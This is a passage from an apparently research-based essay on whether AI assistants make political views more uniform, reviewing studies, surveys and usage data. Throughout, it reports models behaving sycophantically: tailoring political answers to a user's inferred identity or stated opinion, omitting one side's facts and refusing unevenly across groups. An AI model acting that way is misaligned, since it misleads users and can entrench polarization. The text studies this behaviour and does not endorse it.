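Users can reveal their politics through their wording without meaning to. The same researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the closed models' reversals. It switched sides in 20.9% of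 pairs when it had to choose from a list of answers, compared with at most 0.9% for Claude and Gemini. Reversals were rarer when models answered in free text, which is how people normally use assistants, at 9.8% for the open models and 1.2% for the closed ones.

Loaded terms aren't perfect synonyms, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question. But if people on each side habitually use their own side's terms, they will get somewhat different answers even from an assistant that has no other information about them.

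It also matters whether the assistant responds to the user's group or to the user's actual opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving 13 models a user's political identity, a stated opinion, both, or neither. The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved far toward the views it associated with an identity, but slightly away from opinions the user stated. Llama 3.3 was among the least responsive to identity and the most responsive to opinion. In one case, Kimi shifted to the right for a user with a conservative identity who had just expressed a left-leaning view.

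An assistant that adapts its answers to each person's stated opinion should leave the differences between people largely intact. An assistant that adapts to group identity gives similar answers to conservatives who disagree with each other, which could make each party more uniform while preserving the differences between parties.

### What assistants do in conversation

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six models in 7,500 scripted conversations. A simulated user chatted about a topic, gradually revealed a view, and then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal. The user pressed twice more for an answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. A score of 10 meant that abortion should be legal in all cases or, for climate change, full agreement with the scientific consensus. The table shows how the average score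 varied between groups of users, excluding replies that declined to take a position.

| Model | Declined to take a position on abortion | Abortion answers, lowest to highest group | Climate answers, strong skeptics to strong believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 10.0 to 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate | 9.8 to 9.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.8 to 8.4 |
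| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 10.0 to 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 10.0 to 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers | 9.5 to 10.0 |

If the most conservative users were at 0 on abortion and the most liberal at 10, GPT-5.5's answers imply an s of about 0.36, close to the estimate from the biographies. The other models are harder to summarize because they declined to answer so often. DeepSeek adapted strongly when it did answer, but it gave most of its users no position.

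Timoneda also had conversations with an earlier version, Grok 3, collected five months before. On abortion, Grok 3's answers shifted toward the views of both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3's shifted only toward those of conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions' answers averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit that tracked only the average would have missed most of the change.

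Longer arguments can also shift an assistant's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue the opposite side. On a five-point scale, the average gap between person and model fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. When the two moved closer without swapping sides, the model moved more than the person in 62% of cases, or 64% when it also had personal information about the user. The debaters' opinions changed only slightly more than those of participants who had just read a statement.

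The model moved 1.19 points, about a third of the initial gap. A model that has to take an extreme position may drift back toward its usual balanced one, so some of this shift may not be deference to the user. Jiang and colleagues found that the model generally moved toward the middle and didn't adopt the user's view. Participants noticed only part of the change, so some may have thought they were still hearing an opponent after the assistant had conceded much of the argument.

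### Rules on political neutrality

Developers' published rules mostly concern whether an assistant takes sides. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, covers politics under headings that include "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits." In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default, as many professionals do when dealing with the public.

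Both companies also test for even-handedness. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, checks whether a model treats opposing positions alike when asked to help with them, and how often it refuses. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different slants, and grades the replies for bias. Timoneda points out that these tests vary the slant of the request and use single replies. Neither company's published standard explains how an assistant should treat someone whose politics it has inferred during a conversation.

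In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It doesn't apply to the assistants the public uses, but a company that sells similar models to agencies and the public has a reason to make both versions comply. The order allows partisan judgments when the user asks for them, so an assistant could comply and still give conservatives and liberals quite different answers.

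An assistant that declines to take sides still chooses which facts to present. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the judges found that replies left out one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when the model was given no information about the user, 20% when it was given the user's political identity, and 28% when the user had stated an opinion. A refusal also doesn't undo what the assistant has already told the user. DeepSeek and Mistral refused to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but their earlier replies had increasingly leaned toward the user's view.

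Assistants may also decline to take a side more often with some people than with others. Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. In the Japanese study, GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party to 21% of profiles with right-leaning views and 16% of those with left-leaning views.

Neutrality rules could even make assistants more alike. If every product gives the same balanced list of arguments instead of its own verdict, people on both sides get the same information with the same emphasis. That could bring their opinions closer together without either side feeling they had been told what to think.

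### Which answers are most alike

Assistants answer most uniformly when a factual or moral question is settled. All six models Timoneda tested condemned Nazism to every user, including those who expressed sympathy for it. On climate change, four of them gave strong skeptics and strong believers nearly the same answer. The exceptions were Gemma, which declined to take a position in nearly half of its answers to skeptics, and Grok, which sided with skeptics in about a quarter of its answers to them. All six moved toward the user's opinion on a low-stakes question, pineapple on pizza. They can therefore flatter users, so their consistency on climate change comes from how developers trained them.

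Most assistants lean the same way on general questions about healthcare, welfare and the environment, but an assistant that knows the user's politics will shift its answers toward them. Assistants differ more on abortion, partly because some answer and others refuse. Loaded terms change answers most on Gaza and gun control.

Advice on a particular vote is the least predictable. Models gave differing advice on the Swiss referendums, but very similar advice in Japan once they were given a voter's position on a single issue. For forecasting, an s near zero suits settled facts, and an s of about 0.3 suits contested policies when the assistant has information on where the user stands.

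## Do views become more alike after people consult an assistant?

Nobody has yet shown that ordinary conversations with an assistant make political opinions more alike. In an experiment with 4,088 Americans, opinions ended up slightly further apart and the party gap did not narrow. In another, an assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, but mostly on decisions that few of them were likely to have firm views about, such as how much money to give a stranger. There is stronger evidence that assistants make people's writing more alike, but people who write similar texts can still disagree.

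Most assistants lean the same way on broad political questions, so they could make their users' views more alike. That depends on how people react, since two voters can read the same arguments about a tax and come away with opposite impressions of which side won. Persuasion experiments rarely show whether views converge because researchers usually report only the average change.

### Policy proposals

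*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of assistants with the influence of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss policies in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they survey everyone again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting changes of opinion as a legitimate standard because participants have heard opposing views.

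The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. These included giving every adult $1,000 a month and ending greenhouse gas emissions from coal by 2035. Half of the 12 topics were about rules for AI chatbots. Each participant rated one topic's proposals from 0 to 10. Three-quarters of the participants then discussed the topic for about ten minutes with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, none of which had instructions to persuade. The rest, a control group, chatted about travel.

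Average opinion moved much as it had in the deliberative polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the conversations too, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects on every topic except emissions targets, and with 12 topics tested, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

The deliberative polls had also made people's opinions more alike, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 points and the party gap by 0.31. After conversations with assistants, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, while the party gap hardly changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues found that the rise in spread was statistically significant when they compared people's answers before and after, but not clearly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The experiment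 therefore provides no sign that views became more alike, and weak evidence that they became more varied.

Six models could move average opinion in a shared direction without making people more alike, partly because individual conversations differ. Suppose opinions on a proposal have a standard deviation of 3 points, and an assistant moves everyone 3% of the way toward the same answer, which was the central guess for a default answer. The standard deviation falls to 2.91. If each conversation also pushes the user up or down at random, typically by about 0.7 points, it returns to 3. Shifts of that size are plausible, since the average participant's rating changed by 0.94 points on the political questions, although some of that change is just people answering inconsistently.

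Hewitt and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they did not test. Assistants are prone to sycophancy, meaning they agree with users, flatter them or supply support for their existing views. In a discussion group, a stranger from the other party is less likely to do that.

### Decisions where people lean opposite ways

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, directly tested whether a sycophantic assistant drives people apart. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. Others were matters of preference, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a stock fund, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

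Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some final choices straight away and others after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. By default, their opening message to the assistant stated their leaning. The assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with users and flattered them in all 30 tasks.

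The conversations nevertheless pulled people back from their initial leanings. For example, people who leaned toward sending the stranger a lot would send less than similar people who hadn't talked to the assistant, and people who leaned toward sending little would send more. Across all the tasks, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, smaller than it was without the assistant. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

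Few researchers expected this. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the conversations would push the two groups further apart. Only six experts predicted both that the assistant would draw people together and that its sycophancy would work against that effect.

Sycophancy did work against convergence. In a third version of the task, the researchers told the assistant to help participants feel confident about their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and the gap no longer shrank significantly. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary assistant drew people together because it still mentioned points they had missed, which are usually points against their leaning. People also made smaller errors on tasks with correct answers after talking to the ordinary assistant,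 which supports the idea that they were learning something.

The headline figure is probably too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if a conversation made people choose more randomly, groups with opposite leanings would look more alike. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' stated certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

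### Value priorities

People could also come to rank their values more alike, whether or not their opinions on particular policies converge. Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested for this in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 Americans. In each of three rounds, participants read about a real person's dilemma, wrote that person some advice, and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

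Only the second round involved AI. 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think without recommending a choice or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal concerns, especially success and influence, relative to social ones such as tradition and the welfare of others. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the control group. All three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction. But the shift had almost disappeared by the third round, when people wrote about a new dilemma without AI.

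Rahman and colleagues then checked whether people had become more alike. They separated the pattern of each person's priorities from how sharply the person distinguished between them. Someone who puts achievement far above tradition and someone who puts it slightly above have similar patterns but differ in sharpness. Right after the conversations, the patterns were slightly more varied than in the control group, relative to where each group had started. By the third round, they detected no difference between the groups in how varied the patterns were, so participants had not converged on a common ranking.

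By the third round, though, they had become more alike in sharpness. Relative to the control group, variation in sharpness had fallen by 39% of its initial level. Oddly, this appeared only after the average shift had faded. Each group had just 50 people, so someone should repeat the study before anyone builds on the result.

### Why the results differ

The experiments by Hewitt's and Conlon's teams seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Hewitt and colleagues measured how far apart all the opinions were, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups' averages, which they note can move in the opposite direction from the overall spread.

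Suppose four voters rate Measure A at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. The first two lean against the tax and the other two lean toward it, and the pairs' averages are 40 points apart. After consulting an assistant, the same voters rate it at 15, 55, 45 and 85. The pairs' averages are now only 30 points apart, because the two middle voters changed sides. But the other two became more extreme, so the standard deviation of all four ratings rose from 22 to 25.

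Even if nobody became more extreme, the result on leanings would imply a fall of only about 5% in the overall standard deviation, assuming the two groups were equally large and people within each group differed as much as before. A rise of about 7% in the spread within each group would cancel out that fall.

The party gap in *DeliberationBench* is a closer comparison because it is also a distance between two groups, and it didn't shrink. But party attachments usually last, while the leanings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were first reactions to a problem participants had just read about, which are presumably easier to reverse.

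Assistants may draw people together mainly on unfamiliar questions. The gap between leaners shrank by 0.36 standard deviations among people who had initially misunderstood the task and by 0.19 among the rest, although that difference could be due to chance. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports related evidence on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant of the information people received strongly affected their attitudes, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

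But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* were about rules for chatbots, which most participants had probably thought little about, and opinions spread out by nearly the same amount on those as on taxes and climate. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with correct answers and tasks that depended on preferences.

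Sycophancy cannot fully explain the contrast either, because the assistant that drew people together was also sycophantic. Sycophancy may matter more on contested issues, where a user is likely to have heard the opposing arguments already. The assistant then has fewer new points to offer that could offset the effect of its agreeing with the user.

The experiments also differ in how well they rule out changes that would have happened anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made after a conversation with decisions made without one. The clearest evidence that spread rose in *DeliberationBench* comes from comparing people with their own earlier answers. But spread can change just because people answer similar questions again. In Rahman's control group, which had no conversations, the spread of value priorities rose by 11.5% between the first and third rounds. That rise accounts for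 about half of the apparent convergence in the other groups.

Small samples are a bigger problem for measuring spread than for measuring averages. An estimate of a standard deviation from 50 people is typically off by about 10%. Rahman and colleagues calculated that the smallest change in overall spread they could reliably detect was about a quarter of the initial level. *DeliberationBench* was much larger, but its researchers divided participants between 12 topics, which left only about 85 people in the control group for each.

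If a default answer has a weight of 0.03, one consultation would reduce spread by at most about 3%. None of these experiments was large enough to reliably detect a change that small. The experiments are good evidence against large, immediate convergence, but they don't show whether small effects could build up over years of use.

### Chatbots told to agree or disagree

Researchers can produce larger changes by telling a chatbot how to treat the user's opinion. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*) found that short conversations with chatbots told to validate people's views made those views more extreme and made people more certain of them. Chatbots told to challenge people had the opposite effect. If people on both sides of an issue used chatbots that agreed with them, the spread of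 views and the gap between parties would probably both grow.

Hedrih (2026) describes the design in a news article, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, a version that questioned them, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked with GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

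The version without instructions is the most relevant to everyday use. In their summary of the work, Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Aldahoul and colleagues likewise found that default models didn't detectably move opinions.

In the third experiment, Rathje's team separated the effects of facts and flattery. Chatbots made people more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. An assistant could therefore be warm and encouraging without hardening people's opinions, as long as it also presented the other side's facts. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did.

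Rathje's participants preferred chatbots that validated them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings may be compatible, because Rathje's team compared an agreeable chatbot with a disagreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable one with a very agreeable one. People may like some validation but get tired of more. If so, companies have little to gain from making assistants much more sycophantic than they already are.

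Chatbots that challenge people's views can bring opinions closer together. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in which chatbots argued against people's most polarized views on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Participants ended up with less extreme views than people who had talked about something nonpolitical. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Walter instructed GPT-4o to argue for moderate views on American support for Ukraine. Polarization fell, and a month later a weaker effect remained among some participants.

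These chatbots gave liberals and conservatives opposite messages, each aimed at moving the user toward the middle. An ordinary assistant does nearly the reverse when it shifts its answers toward the user's views. The experiments show that a company could design an assistant to reduce polarization, but not that current assistants do.

Conversations can also change how divided people think the country is without changing their own positions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties. Some people talked to a supposed opponent who agreed with them. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, they saw the parties as less far apart on the issue, by about a fifth of the gap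 they had perceived beforehand. They also felt warmer toward the other party. Their own opinions didn't detectably change, so a drop in perceived division doesn't by itself show that views have become more alike. Nearly all the effects had faded in a follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

### Political comments after ChatGPT's launch

Outside the laboratory, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied how discussion on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, changed after ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022. For their paper, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, they collected 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and the three months after the release, and from the same months a year earlier. They compared the change around the release with the change at the same time in the previous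 year to cancel out ordinary seasonal shifts.

To score political slant, the researchers matched the wording of comments with phrases that Democrats and Republicans had used in Congress. "Gun violence" counted as more Democratic and "gas prices" as more Republican. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning commenters became more liberal and those by conservative-leaning commenters became more conservative, while comments by people without a clear leaning hardly changed. Each shift was only about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, but most comments lie so close to the middle that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most partisan 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile.

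Wang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to sycophancy. Replies that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the political stance of the post they answered. Because people on social media mostly talk to others on their own side, this echoing would reinforce partisan positions more often than it would soften disagreements.

The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, which weakens the study. They relied on signs such as longer comments, more predictable wording and AI-text detector scores, and they labeled the 30% of comments with the least human-looking scores as AI-assisted. On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being human. Yet about three-quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed, so people must have written most of those comments. The label may therefore reflect writing style as much as AI use.

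The release also came three weeks after the midterm elections. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other start dates, including earlier ones, and found no similar polarization. This makes the election a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other events that winter. They also stress that they measured what people posted, not what people believed.

### Why similar texts need not mean similar opinions

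Convergence is easier to find in writing than in opinions. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which AI help improved individual pieces of writing but reduced the variety of ideas across writers.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays about self-driving cars, using comments from human experts. Students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT was available. The researchers then used software that represents each text's meaning as a point in space, with similar texts close together. The students' own revisions had moved the points short distances in various directions. All three models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. This happened even when the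 researchers asked for only minimal edits.

AI models can move texts toward a shared standard, whether the texts start above or below it. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI revision lowered the average originality score of the most original essays from 2.86 to 2.05 and raised the score of the least original from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of this change may be a statistical artifact, because an essay that scores unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time.

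The revisions by Abdulhai's team can't have changed the students' opinions about self-driving cars, because the students had finished their essays years earlier.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made people's political writing sound more similar in confidence. The standard deviation of how confident writers seemed to readers fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points out of 100. Most of the change came from people whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure. They seemed about 18 points more confident with AI help, while people who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3 points.

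The position a text takes can also be misleading. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. In Röttger's experiments, by contrast, AI help made writers seem more extreme. This is most likely because Röttger's team always gave the assistant the writer's own position, while people in the other experiment could ask for an essay without taking one. The people who wrote neutral essays may not have been neutral themselves. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, and those who relied on it heavily may have already cared less about the question.

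Texts also seem to converge less when people do the writing themselves. Rahman's participants talked to an assistant and then wrote their own advice in a box that didn't allow pasting. They used words and ideas from their conversations, but their advice was no more alike across people than advice in the control group. Participants had asked different questions and borrowed from different replies.

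Uniform writing can still affect the opinions of both writers and readers. The autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci's team showed that writing with a slanted assistant can shift the writer's own view. Röttger and colleagues found that the more the AI had distorted the writer's image, the more people trusted AI-assisted writers and were persuaded by AI writing. But persuasive texts don't necessarily make their readers agree with each other, because assistants write them for people on every side.

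## How many people ask assistants about politics, and what competes with them?

About one adult in ten uses an assistant for news or election information. Television, news sites and social media each reach several times as many. But many people who never ask a chatbot about politics probably still see AI-written answers to political questions, because most American adults read AI summaries in search results.

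### Political questions in real conversations

In the largest count of what people ask, Zu found at least one political message in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations. Most of these messages asked for information or for help with a text. In WildChat, the biggest of the three collections, only 8.2% of political conversations included the user's own opinion.

Zu defined politics broadly enough to include requests to explain a welfare benefit or draft a complaint to a government agency. Elections and voting made up 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, while policy and government services each made up about 18.7%.

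None of the collections is a sample of the public. WildChat comes from people who agreed to let researchers record and release their chats, which might put off someone with a sensitive question. Another comes from a website where people compare models, and the third from conversations that users chose to publish. The political share was 3.3% in WildChat and 3.9% on the comparison site, but 18.7% in the published conversations, presumably because people publish what they think others will want to read. Zu's classifier also tended to label too many messages as political. People who checked a set of messages disagreed with about 23% of its "political" labels.

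In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to OpenAI figures that Zu cites. If between 1% and 4% of those messages were political, people sent ChatGPT roughly 180 million to 720 million political messages a week, and the average user sent between about one a month and one a week. If 4.8% of the political messages concerned elections, that would be about 9 million to 35 million election messages a week worldwide.

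This assumes that ChatGPT's users resemble the people in Zu's collections, and that a share of conversations approximates a share of messages. The totals are probably higher now, because the user figures are more than a year old and use has kept growing.

Interest in politics also rises sharply around big events. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, the political share of American conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points. The overall share in North America for the whole period was 2.3%. Americans' political conversations also became 8.5 percentage points more likely to include a stated opinion.

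### What people report in surveys

Two to three weeks before the November 2026 midterms, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. That is around 22 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere. Only 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which is about 3% of all adults, or 9 million people. Some voters research their ballots in the last few days, so the final numbers may have been higher.

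Other polls from 2026 gave quite different figures:

- In April, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). That leaves up to 44% who did so at least occasionally.
- In May, 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).
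- In June, 9% of voters told pollsters for the newsletter Anchor Change that they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter.

The questions probably explain much of the difference. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a tariff was might count as a user in April but not in October.

In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% said they had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote, or up to 13% of eligible voters. But only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information. About half of those who had used chatbots for politics said this had influenced their perspective, though Cohen's and Krügel's experiments showed that people are poor judges of such influence.

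Assistants are a minor source of news as well. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), but only 1% of people called AI their main source. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette (2026) reports that use for news is not rising in Britain and the United States.

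### Answers people didn't ask for

Search engines are probably the largest source of incidental exposure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. In the poll that Caucus AI describes, 62% of voters planned to use Google to learn about candidates, about four times as many as planned to use a chatbot.

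It is unclear how many political searches produce an AI summary. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns its summaries off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, but shows them for background questions. A voter may therefore see an AI-written answer about what a ballot measure would do but only headlines about the latest scandal. The experiment by Xu's team suggests that such answers can influence opinions, since slanted summaries shifted people's attitudes on health topics.

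On X, users can tag Grok in a public thread, and everyone who reads the thread can see its reply. One reply can therefore give a cue to many people who have never consulted an assistant. Grok may adapt its answer to the person who asked, but every reader sees the same text, whatever their politics. A public reply could therefore influence people more uniformly than separate private conversations with the same people would.

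Writing aids reach people who aren't looking for information. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Most of that work has nothing to do with politics, but a charity employee might ask for a leaflet about housing, or a student for an essay on immigration. In the Swedish test in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Grok and DeepSeek were more likely than GPT to answer neutral requests with text that supported only the proposition. Someone who asked them for a neutral draft could end up editing a one-sided one.

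### The competition

The table combines the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, the American poll that Caucus AI describes, and the Reuters Institute's figures on news use. Most of the Reuters Institute's figures appear in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). A dash means the sources give no comparable figure.

| Source | British voters, 2024: used for political information | American voters, 2026: likely to use to learn about candidates | 48 markets, 2026: used for news |
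|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 54% | – | 52% |
| Newspapers, news articles or news sites | 27% | 68% | 51% |
| Social media | 36% | 53% | 54% (includes video networks) |
| Search engines | 29% | 62% | – |
| Friends, family or colleagues | – | 62% | – |
| Candidates' websites | – | 57% | – |
| AI chatbots | 9% | 15% | 10% |

The three columns measure different things, but chatbots come last in each. The table understates the reach of parties, because people get party cues from the news and friends as well as from candidates' websites.

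A third of people who get news from chatbots also ask them whether a news source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute. Cues from other sources limit an assistant's influence less if people ask the assistant which of them to believe. For example, a voter might see an advertisement claiming that Measure A would raise her taxes and ask Claude whether that is true. If Claude answers that the measure renews an existing tax, that could undo the advertisement's effect, even though she saw the advertisement first.

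### Replacing opinion leaders or informing them

In 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in an Ohio county through the presidential campaign and concluded that conversations with other people often influenced them more than radio or newspapers did. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), which describes a two-step flow of communication. Information first reaches opinion leaders, who follow the news more closely than the people around them and pass it on with their own judgment. Opinion leaders can be ordinary people, such as a coworker who always knows what is on the ballot.

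An assistant could replace that coworker. Suppose ten voters would each have asked a different friend about Measure A. Some friends would have favored it and others opposed it. If the voters all ask ChatGPT instead, they will hear roughly the same answer, except where it tailors its answer to each of them. Their views could grow more alike even if ChatGPT were no more persuasive than their friends.

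Alternatively, the friends could ask ChatGPT and pass on what they learn. Its answer would then reach people who never use an assistant, and it would come recommended by a friend. Listeners might not know where the information came from, in which case a warning that ChatGPT was biased wouldn't make them more skeptical. But a committed Republican and a committed Democrat would probably repeat different parts of the same answer, so this route seems more likely to shift average opinion than to narrow the gap between the parties.

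Current usage fits the second route better. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also high among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%). In the Caucus AI poll, 9% of voters who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress planned to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. However, heavy news consumers aren't always the people whose advice their friends want, and these surveys don't show how often users pass on what an assistant told them.

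There are also some signs that assistants are replacing conversations with friends. Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42% do. A friend who follows politics used to be an obvious person to ask. In 2006, Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim argued that targeted media were already turning the two-step flow into a one-step flow, in which messages reach each individual directly. Assistants go further because they can also reply to that person's questions.

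### Do partisans choose different assistants?

So far there is little sign that ordinary users choose their assistants by party, although Democrats and Republicans often watch different television channels. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots. In a consumer survey by the market research firm EMI, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. Democrats are somewhat more likely to use AI often at work, but the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for education, according to *The Politics of AI* (2026).

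The market also leaves limited room for users to sort by party. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Even if every Grok user were a Republican, fewer than one in five Republicans would use it. Only 49% of adults use any chatbot, but the shares for the seven products in the survey add up to 116%, so the average user has tried more than two.

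Sorting could still grow. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that campaign professionals already seem to have split, with Democrats using Claude, though these professionals are not typical users. If conservatives moved to Grok in large numbers, they would get a different default answer and also an assistant that accommodates them. Timoneda found that Grok accommodated its users even on gun control, where they had revealed no opinion.

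For now, the way each product adapts to its users probably matters more than the differences between products.

### Where reach is high and rivals are few

Young adults are the easiest group for assistants to reach. In the Caucus AI poll, 21% of voters under 35 planned to learn about candidates from a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65. So did 21% of voters of color, compared with 12% of white voters. But voters under 35 have plenty of other sources, and 69% planned to use social media. Undecided voters were less likely to use any of the sources in the poll, including chatbots. Caucus AI argues that chatbot users could decide a close election. That is possible, but many of them already know which party they support.

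Assistants may face less competition on particular issues than among particular groups of people. These issues include local ballot questions, such as Measure A, and public services, which came up far more often than elections in WildChat. Parties rarely tell people how to appeal a benefits decision, and an assistant's answer could affect what someone thinks of the benefit itself.

Assistants may also have fewer rivals in countries where the government restricts the media. Zu found that political conversations were more common in countries with closed internets (3.9%) than in those with open ones (2.9%), and most common in sub-Saharan Africa (5.8%). This may be because people turn to AI when other political information is scarce, expensive or censored. But the people who reach a foreign chatbot from such places may be unusually interested in politics, so these shares are weak evidence of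 how much of the wider population an assistant reaches.

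## Did earlier mass media make public opinion more uniform?

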